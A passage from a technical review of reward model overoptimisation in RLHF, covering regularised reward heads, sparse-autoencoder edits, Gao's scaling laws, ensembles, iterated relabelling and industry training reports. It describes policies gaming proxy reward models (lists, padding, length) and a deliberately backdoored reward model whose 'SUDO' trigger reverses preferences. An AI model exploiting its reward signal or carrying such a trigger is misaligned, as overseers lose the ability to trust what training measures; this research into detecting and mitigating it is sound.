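Hong and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policies with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, ArmoRM's scores for the policy's responses stopped improving about halfway through training, but they kept rising when the zero-sum penalty was used.

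The experiments with the 8-billion-parameter reward models used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers and a statistical correction reduces the advantage of long ones. The starting policy had a win rate of 2.59%. Training against Skywork's reward model raised it to 8.41%, while training against the reward model with the penalty raised it to 9.02%. The paper's "7% increase" is the relative difference between the last two figures, which differ by 0.6 percentage points.

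The change in answer length is much clearer. Answers became 40% shorter than the starting policy's with the penalty, but only 3% shorter with Skywork's reward model. This fits the RM-Bench results, since a reward model less affected by style rewards padding less. It is good evidence that the new reward model had different preferences, but it is still unclear whether the narrower range of hidden-state lengths produced them.

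### Keeping the hidden states useful for writing text

Another explanation is that reward training may distort features from pretraining that would have helped on new text. The gradient on a chosen response's hidden state points along the reward head's weights, which are random at the start, so the first updates move the hidden states in a direction unrelated to quality.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original unembedding alongside the new head. Both read the same hidden states. The reward head learns from comparisons, while the unembedding continues to learn to generate text:

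loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss

The second term has a small weight, with α set to 0.01. The researchers tried three versions of it. Two were based on direct preference optimisation, and the third and simplest, which just makes the chosen response more probable, was the most reliable. Their derivation starts from a reward model trained against a policy that tries to exploit it. The final method loosens the mathematical link between reward and policy, so the derivation gives a reason for using the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

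They trained models based on Gemma 2B on a collection of comparisons called Unified-Feedback and tested them on held-out pairs and two unfamiliar data sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. They also trained a head on frozen hidden states:

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
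|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen hidden states | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text-generation loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen hidden states | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen hidden states | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
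| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The results with 8,000 pairs are the best evidence of distortion. Ordinary training was 3.9 points more accurate than freezing the hidden states on familiar pairs, but 3.7 points less accurate on HHH-Alignment. With more data, ordinary training overtook the frozen model on HHH-Alignment too, so the damage is not permanent. The frozen model hardly improved with 50 times as much data, so improving only the head would not have been enough, at least with the kind of head used here.

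The text-generation loss raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 6.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points at the three sizes, and on MT-Bench by 2.1, 3.9 and 2.2 points. On both benchmarks, training on 40,000 pairs with the loss gave better results than training on 400,000 without it. The gains on familiar pairs were 2.9, 2.7 and 1.1 points, smaller than on HHH-Alignment at every size. Someone who checked only familiar pairs, using the most training data, might have concluded that the extra loss hardly mattered.

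Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the text-generation loss with a term that raised the chosen response's score instead of its probability. This didn't help with 40,000 pairs and helped only slightly with 400,000, so the benefit of the text-generation loss doesn't come merely from emphasizing chosen responses. They also compared their default head, which has an extra layer of 1,024 units, with a plain linear one. With Mistral 7B, the linear head did better on RewardBench after training on 400,000 pairs (79.5 against 77.6) and about equally well after 40,000. The more flexible head, which still outputs one number, therefore brought no consistent gain. Textual reward models make a larger change by judging through text.

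Le and colleagues' penalty for moving hidden states away from those of a frozen copy also protects pretrained features and improves transfer, which suggests that protecting these features helps. But the text-generation loss also teaches the network to model good answers in the preference data, and that may help by itself. The loss also needs tuning. With a more standard form of it and 40,000 pairs, raising α from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, close to the 70.3% of ordinary training.

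Reward models trained with the text-generation loss gave better results in policy optimisation. When the 7-billion-parameter reward models chose among up to 405 responses, the gold score reached about 1.5 with the text-generation loss, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. With PPO and no KL penalty, the gold score fell early in training under the ordinary reward models but kept rising under those with the text-generation loss. These policies answered prompts from the same collection as the reward models' training data, which is an easier test than an unfamiliar collection.

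### Training on ratings of separate attributes

The advantage didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar prompts. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Skywork's comparisons and optimised policies on Unified-Feedback prompts. With Gemma 2B and the text-generation loss, the gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as n increased. With Mistral 7B, the gold score showed no clear decline under either this method or ordinary training.

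Their alternative, SMORM, gives the network two heads on a shared hidden state. One is an ordinary scalar head trained on comparisons. The other is trained with squared error to predict ratings that people or language models gave for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Afterwards, an engineer can use either head's scores or average the two.

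The most informative version of SMORM uses only the scalar head after training. It has the same form as any other Bradley-Terry reward model, so any improvement must come from how training on the ratings changed the network. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, this version scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for ordinary training and 69.5 for the text-generation loss with a linear head. In the unfamiliar policy tests, it produced steadily rising gold scores under both PPO and best-of-n sampling, and did about as well as the two heads together.

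Zhang and colleagues also combined the outputs of two separate networks, one for comparisons and one for ratings. This pair did worse than an ordinary reward model in best-of-n sampling because the ratings network was weak. The ratings helped more through shared hidden states than as a separate output. This is fairly strong evidence that a linear scalar head can do better when given better hidden states.

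The reason the hidden states improved is less clear. Ratings add information that comparisons lack, and in the largest experiment, training with ratings also used 240,000 additional responses. Squared error may also limit how large the scores grow. Separate ratings for quality and length would not be enough to remove a learned shortcut. In the earlier example with two features, the hidden state already represented quality and length separately, but the scalar head still gave them equal weight.

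The paper proves that a response's average attribute score is at least c times its scalar score minus a constant ε, provided that the two kinds of label are positively correlated. But the theorem also assumes that hidden states have bounded length. This bounds both scores, so an inequality of this form holds for any pair of heads if ε is large enough. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is small, which has to be checked in each network.

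### Finding the features that reverse a preference

All these remedies retrain the network, which changes many things at once. A more precise test would keep the weights fixed and change only part of the hidden state. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attempts this with sparse autoencoders.

The difficulty with editing hidden states directly is that each of their numbers contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and back again:

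z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on the sum of the entries in z. The penalty makes the network represent each text with few active entries, called features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as the presence of a warning.

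The study looks for small edits that should leave people's preference unchanged but reverse the reward model's, and produces them in three ways. In the first, the researchers use the gradient to find the words that most affect each score and have GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, repeating the process until the ranking flips. In the second, they append a warning to the better response and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. The third uses a reward model deliberately corrupted during training so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

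A small classifier is then trained to detect the reversals from the difference between the two responses' features. It works far better with the autoencoder's sparse features than with raw hidden states, where the relevant differences are barely detectable. The raw hidden states must contain this information, since they are the autoencoder's only input, but it is mixed with everything else they encode.

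*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes two ways to correct a reward model. The first finds the features whose activation rises most when the researchers edit the text, then sets those features to zero or reverses their sign before the rest of the network computes the score. The second learns a different adjustment for each input. The paper reports that both methods greatly reduced the number of wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination, with little loss on unedited text, and that they did better than the same kind of intervention on raw hidden states.

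This is closer to a causal test than retraining is, because the loss, the data and the head stay the same, but it has weaknesses. Replacing h with its reconstruction ĥ loses some information, which may account for part of any change in the score. An appended warning that the answer is misleading is also not quite neutral, since it might reasonably make a reader trust the answer less. Finally, the features come from edits that the researchers designed, and a policy in training may find other edits.

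The harmful paraphrases found by search don't contradict the earlier tests, in which ordinary paraphrasing did little damage. Most rewordings are harmless, but a search that follows the reward model's gradient can find the exceptions. Suppressing the features behind these exceptions shows that those features caused the reversed preferences. Their influence may come from pretraining, the preference comparisons or the Bradley-Terry loss, but the source can't be identified by intervening on a trained network.

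## Experiments that optimise a policy against a known gold standard

To find out when policy training starts to do harm, researchers have to judge the policy's responses at many points during training. This takes a great many human comparisons, because the differences between responses are small and people disagree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, and most later experiments copy this design.

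### A reward model in place of the human

The large reward model, called the gold model, scores pairs of responses from the reference policy and labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and use the gold model to score the policy's responses throughout training. Because the gold model can label any number of responses, they can change one factor at a time, such as the size of the proxy or the amount of data, and plot the gold score over training again.

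Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth for testing. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten responses, but picked an answer about a tornado from 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge answer to 0.90 for the tornado answer, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

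### The shape of the curves

Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward is approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. Since d² is the KL divergence, the best-of-n formula says that the policy gains α for each unit of d but loses β for each nat.

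If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The gold reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt, and its height is α²/(4β) = 1.25. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) = e², a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and its height is βd = 1.48.

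| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 |
| 100 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

These coefficients are invented, but they reproduce two of the paper's findings. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and it peaks at a higher gold reward. It needs more KL divergence because each step starts from the policy the last step produced, whereas best-of-n only picks among responses the reference policy already writes. A KL divergence of 10 nats may therefore be heavy optimisation for best-of-n but light for reinforcement learning. The two methods look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward instead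 of KL divergence.

The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. But the best-of-n formula, which they settled on after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for policies that have barely moved from their starting point. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

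### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of β. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so β alone accounted for the difference between weak and strong proxies. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak's height to 3.0 and moves it from 55 nats to about 400.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not help, because the proxies needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons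 lowered it to 0.655.

Increasing the policy's size did not make it exploit the proxy's errors more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might not follow their curves at all.

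Gao and colleagues relate α and β to different kinds of error. Normally distributed noise that is independent of quality can lower α but cannot produce a peak, because it accounts for only a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward. They attribute β mainly to the proxy's failure on responses unlike its training data, such as when it keeps rewarding length after longer responses have stopped being better. β would then measure how badly a reward model handles unfamiliar text. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the shape of the curves. An error already present in familiar text could also produce a peak if it affected only rare responses, like the misjudged answers in the earlier three-class example.

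Size also mattered in a newer experiment with judges that write out their verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger judges produced policies that did better on the gold standard, and that the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. It also reports that a judge taken from partway through its training could produce a better policy than the finished judge, and that accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict which judge would produce the better policy.

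### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. A policy kept at 20 nats by a penalty had no higher gold reward than an unpenalised policy that passed through 20 nats during training. The penalised policy had a higher *proxy* reward at the same distance, so the gap between the two rewards was wider.

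The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It could keep a policy from going past the peak, but it did not lead the policy towards better responses on the way. This agrees with the theory, because the penalty takes no account of how reliable a score is. The researchers caution that the result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still be useful, because an engineer without a gold model can't see where the peak is and needs some way to stop before it.

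### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Aouad and colleagues set out to determine how far more comparisons might push the peak outwards. They used a theorem about choosing among responses, followed by an experiment in the style of Gao's.

In the theorem, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a policy then uses the labels to pick a relevant response. If the policy may move at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores the rewards, its expected gain satisfies

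gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Moving a distribution by K nats can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which gives the K term in the minimum. The data term comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant responses that were compared. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

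The paper also proves that a policy can come close to this limit. If the M comparisons cover every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, they give the set's complete ranking, and the policy can pick the highest-ranked relevant member. When both K and the data are large, this method guarantees a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula don't change the rate of growth.

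Raising the data limit takes many more comparisons. If σ is 1 and every response is relevant, the limit is 4.2 for 3,000 comparisons, 4.7 for 30,000 and 5.2 for 300,000. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

The minimum implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should grow by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidates. The rule gives only the budget's rate of growth, because p is unknown for real text.

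Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3 as the gold model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, giving 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting the same responses with the exponential formula for the ideal policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

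They fitted this peak with the formula a + b√(log M), where a and b are free parameters. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between the ten amounts of data. For the smallest proxy and best-of-n sampling, its R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth in proportion to √M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. With Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels, the formula's R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

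The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish at roughly a logarithmic rate, but it is weaker evidence for the square root in √(log M). A formula with log M instead reached an R² of 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root does fit better for the larger proxies, which were trained on noiseless labels.

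It is also unclear whether the theorem's mechanism produced the curve. In the theorem, a policy can gain only by choosing responses that someone has compared, but the experiment used new test prompts, so the proxies had to generalise to responses outside their data. The number p is supposed to represent this generalisation, but nobody measured it. The gold rewards also departed slightly from a normal distribution, with a longer tail of bad responses on all four prompts the researchers examined.

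The researchers enlarged the data set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The amount of data and the variety of prompts it covered therefore rose together, and either could explain the gain. An experiment that spread 600 comparisons over 600 prompts would help to separate the two effects.

The experiment also didn't train any policy. Best-of-n sampling with 8,192 candidates moves about 8 nats from the reference policy, and both methods could only choose among responses that the reference policy had already written. PPO can reach responses that the reference policy would almost never write, and it uses KL divergence at a different rate, so a KL budget found with best-of-n can't be carried over to it. The fits describe the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about the budget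 rests on the theorem. The theorem predicts only that the gain levels off. The gold reward falls only if the proxy is confidently wrong about something, whereas the theorem assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the labels and therefore rates an unknown response as average.

### Ensembles as a test for individual error

Testing remedies can help show where those confident errors come from. If they come from accidents of one training run, such as the random starting weights of the scalar head, several reward models trained on the same data should make different errors, and combining the models should help. The models will share any errors that come from the data.

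In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five proxy reward models. The models differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. The first method takes the mean score, the second takes the lowest, and the third takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

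Suppose five proxies all score a good answer at 2, while four of them score a bad answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 9. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2.6, so averaging the scores would select it. Using the lowest score would select the good answer, because the bad answer's lowest score is 1. Subtracting a variance penalty from the mean would also select the good answer. With λ at 0.5, the bad answer gets 2.6 − 5.1 = −2.5, while the good answer has no variance and stays at 2. If all five proxies scored the bad answer at 9, all three methods would select it.

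The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments 44 million. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 candidates, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

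PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final reward considerably. Coste and colleagues also measured the variance between the five proxies' scores during PPO. When the policy maximised the mean score, the variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about two and a half times with noisy ones. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Without the variance penalty, the policy had evidently moved towards responses that some proxies overrated and others did not, which is direct evidence that the errors of individual proxies contribute to overoptimisation.

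This benefit may not require separate networks. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached several linear heads to one shared network and found that this design performed about as well as a full ensemble while using much less memory and time.

Ensembles looked less effective when Eisenstein and colleagues tested them on human preferences. They combined T5 reward models in groups of five, fine-tuned on the same data from either one pretrained network or five different ones. A larger T5 model, trained on the same human comparisons, scored the results. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with five different pretrainings to 90%. For reinforcement learning,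 they trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty weights. With weak penalties, some policies got higher proxy reward but lower scores from the larger model. This was most pronounced with single reward models, also common with ensembles that shared pretraining, and rarest with ensembles that did not. Part of the error therefore comes from pretraining, and averaging reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network cannot remove it.

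Some errors survived even in the most varied ensembles. The researchers identified five habits that policies developed because every member of the ensemble rewarded them:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
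- Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries made them much shorter.
- The same policies left out numbers.

The list habit is the most informative, because preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to reward them. Yet reward models with different pretraining seeds all extrapolated towards rewarding lists. The data did contain a small preference for length, which training amplified enormously. In the earlier example with quality and length, five heads trained by gradient descent from zero would all end at equal weights, so an ensemble would be as wrong as any single head. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad but can agree far from the training data, where they all extrapolate the same way.

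The ensemble members trained on comparisons all used the Bradley-Terry loss, so their shared error doesn't show whether that loss is the cause. The scorers for factual consistency did not use it, and learned instead from a data set that labels whether one text follows from another. They also shared an error, and ensembles helped them least. This is evidence that the problem is not specific to pairwise comparison. The scalar output could still be a cause, since all of these models had one.

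### Fresh labels, averaged weights and adversarial examples

The most direct way to test whether gaps in the comparison data cause overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons on the responses the policy has learned to write. If overoptimisation shrinks when the reward model is retrained with these comparisons and nothing else changes, their absence caused that part of it.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the effect of replacing the proxy during optimisation. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new proxy for each step and unchanged coefficients, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single proxy. In the example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 with one round and would reach 3.5 with four rounds over the same total distance. Relabelling removes only the loss that β describes, so the loss to random noise,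 which α describes, remains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxy reward models. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new proxy on the labels. The KL penalty was almost zero, so policies could diverge from the reference policy by hundreds of nats.

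In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances whenever each round's policy started afresh from the reference policy. Proxies trained on the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results. The last of these proxies had four times as much data as the first, so this result alone doesn't show that the source of the data matters. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, which was trained on the same number. The responses in those later comparisons came from an optimised policy. This result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that thin coverage causes overoptimisation.

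The improvement may be larger than an engineer would see in practice. Gao's proxies barely beat chance with 1,000 comparisons, so Wolf's first round may have been unusually easy to improve on. The gains also flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Even in later rounds, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy moved beyond the responses in the latest data.

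Gao's formula assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, which turned out to be risky. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had reduced the variety of the policy's responses, so there were few good alternatives for a better proxy to reward. Starting from weights halfway between the old policy's and its earlier ones gave steady improvement on average, but not for runs that had already overoptimised badly. This isn't a fair test of the formula, because each round trained for a fixed 6,000 steps and could run past its peak, but it does show that correcting the reward model does not automatically correct a policy that has already exploited it.

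The same experiment tested averaging the reward models' weights to make a single network, instead of running several models and combining their scores. This is the idea behind WARM (weight averaged reward models), which did better than ensembles in earlier work that Wolf and colleagues cite. In their experiment, averaging the weights of the proxies from successive rounds worked about as well as averaging their scores, and neither was clearly better than using the latest proxy alone. This did not directly test WARM, because the proxies had learned from different policies' responses. With proxies of 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons, so experiments with smaller proxies may understate the benefit of combining models.

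Fresh labels correct a reward model's errors after a policy has found them. Adversarial training, the subject of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), aims to find them sooner. In one such method, REFORM, researchers searched for a reward model's errors and retrained it on the corrected responses. Like relabelling, adversarial training tests whether the data cause the errors, because it changes the data and keeps the scalar head. To show convincingly that the choice of examples made the difference, an experiment would also need to train a second proxy on an equal number of ordinary new comparisons. A response that the reward model scores wrongly may also fool a hurried labeler, and experiments with a gold model hide this problem because the gold model labels every query immediately.

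### What a gold model cannot show

The gold model is itself a learned scorer and can be wrong. In the riddle about the thing full of holes, the response that the proxy scored highest among 30,000 was a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, a sponge, so by the experiment's standard the extra optimisation had improved the result. Gao and colleagues say that their results leave out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

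An optimised policy also writes text that is unfamiliar to the gold model. A gold model trained on human comparisons can make the same mistakes as its proxies, especially if they come from the same family of networks. The gold score would then miss any fault that both models reward, and quality as judged by people might decline before the gold score does. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this in their own evaluation. They compared responses using both the large T5 judge and PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on their preference data. Under reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed more cases in which responses got worse as policies moved further from the starting policy. The T5 judge, which was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, had overrated the policies optimised against them.

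Gold labels are also simpler than human labels. They all come from a single score per response, so they contain no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no disagreements between groups of people who want different things. When researchers add noise, they flip labels at random or draw them from the Bradley-Terry formula. The proxy's central assumption, that a single score can represent the preferences, is therefore true by construction, so these experiments can't measure the harm done when it is false.

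In Gao's experiments, the true reward was a single number, computed by a network with a scalar head like the proxy's, and the labels had no noise. Policies still overoptimised, so their failure can't be explained by human preferences being too complex for one score. The proxies had too few comparisons or too little capacity to recover the true score, and larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage.

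## Reports from the training of released models

Developers who train models for release have no gold model to check against, and they can rarely afford to repeat a run to find out why it failed. Their reports provide less evidence about causes than controlled experiments do, but they describe which problems arise at full scale and what engineers do about them.

### Fresh comparisons for each new policy

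In *Llama 2* (2023), their paper on a family of chat models, Meta's engineers warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is never exposed to the new kinds of response that the policy writes after each round of RLHF. They therefore collected human comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest policies' responses before each round of training. They trained five successive RLHF versions and collected 1.4 million comparisons of their own.

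The reward models became more accurate as the batches accumulated. But each batch made the data larger as well as more recent, so this improvement doesn't show how much freshness mattered. Wolf and colleagues' experiment, which held the number of comparisons constant, is better evidence.

Accuracy can also fall simply because a better policy gives the reward model harder pairs to judge. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with labelers on 80.7% of the pairs where they found one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. If both of a policy's answers are good, accuracy will drop even on familiar text.

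Meta used one scalar reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so a threshold like this has to be checked against labels. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

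Meta later used a similar cycle for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of the chat model behind these characters. For each generation, they collected data from recent conversations, trained Bradley-Terry reward models that started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and then updated the chat model. They left out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to rely on these features.

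They also trained a pairwise model, which takes two responses together and predicts which is better. They used only the ordinary reward model for reinforcement learning, but evaluated the resulting policies with both models. As in an ensemble, the pairwise model may catch errors in the ordinary reward model that the policy has exploited. But both models started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same preference data, so they probably share many errors.

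### Prompts from the reward model's own data

The most direct report that unfamiliar text can ruin a training run comes from NVIDIA. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made RLHF unstable or even led to "training collapse", a breakdown of the policy's training. They attribute this to inaccurate or misleading rewards.

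NVIDIA's solution was to take the RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data. The policy's responses to those prompts are still new, and in earlier tests reward models performed worse on new responses than on new prompts. NVIDIA's experience is compatible with this result, since unfamiliar prompts also lead the policy to write unfamiliar responses. The drawback is that the policy gets no direct preference training on requests missing from the reward model's data.

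The reward model is conventional, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters and a scalar head. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss for one pass over 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 of the pairs came from the public data sets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

In the remaining pairs, the preferred answer is a good one from a weaker language model, and the rejected answer is a bad one from a stronger model. To get bad answers that were not too easy to spot, the researchers rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic and had the stronger model answer the new version, which produced a fluent answer that misses the original question. A reward model that favours the stronger model's style will rank such a pair wrongly, so these pairs discourage the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM.

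Wang and colleagues also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because automatic checks are more reliable for those answers. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on AIME25, a test made from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, by 2%. This result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar text than the unstable runs. HelpSteer3 includes questions on science, technology and mathematics, so the reward model may have scored the answers badly even on a familiar kind of prompt.

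For the training itself, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the advantage of a response is

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so scores that are close together don't weaken the update. Two answers that score 0.44 and 0.40 get advantages of 1 and −1, just like two answers that score 2 and 1. But if the gap of 0.04 is only noise, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference.

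One part of the recipe relies on the reward model's score on out-of-distribution text. The reward model normally scores only the policy's final answer, without the reasoning. When the policy runs out of space before it finishes reasoning, the reward model scores the whole unfinished text. Wang and colleagues say that such text usually scores low because the reward model never trained on anything like it. The low scores are useful because they discourage rambling, but another reward model might score the same text highly.

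### Larger reward models and stabilising techniques

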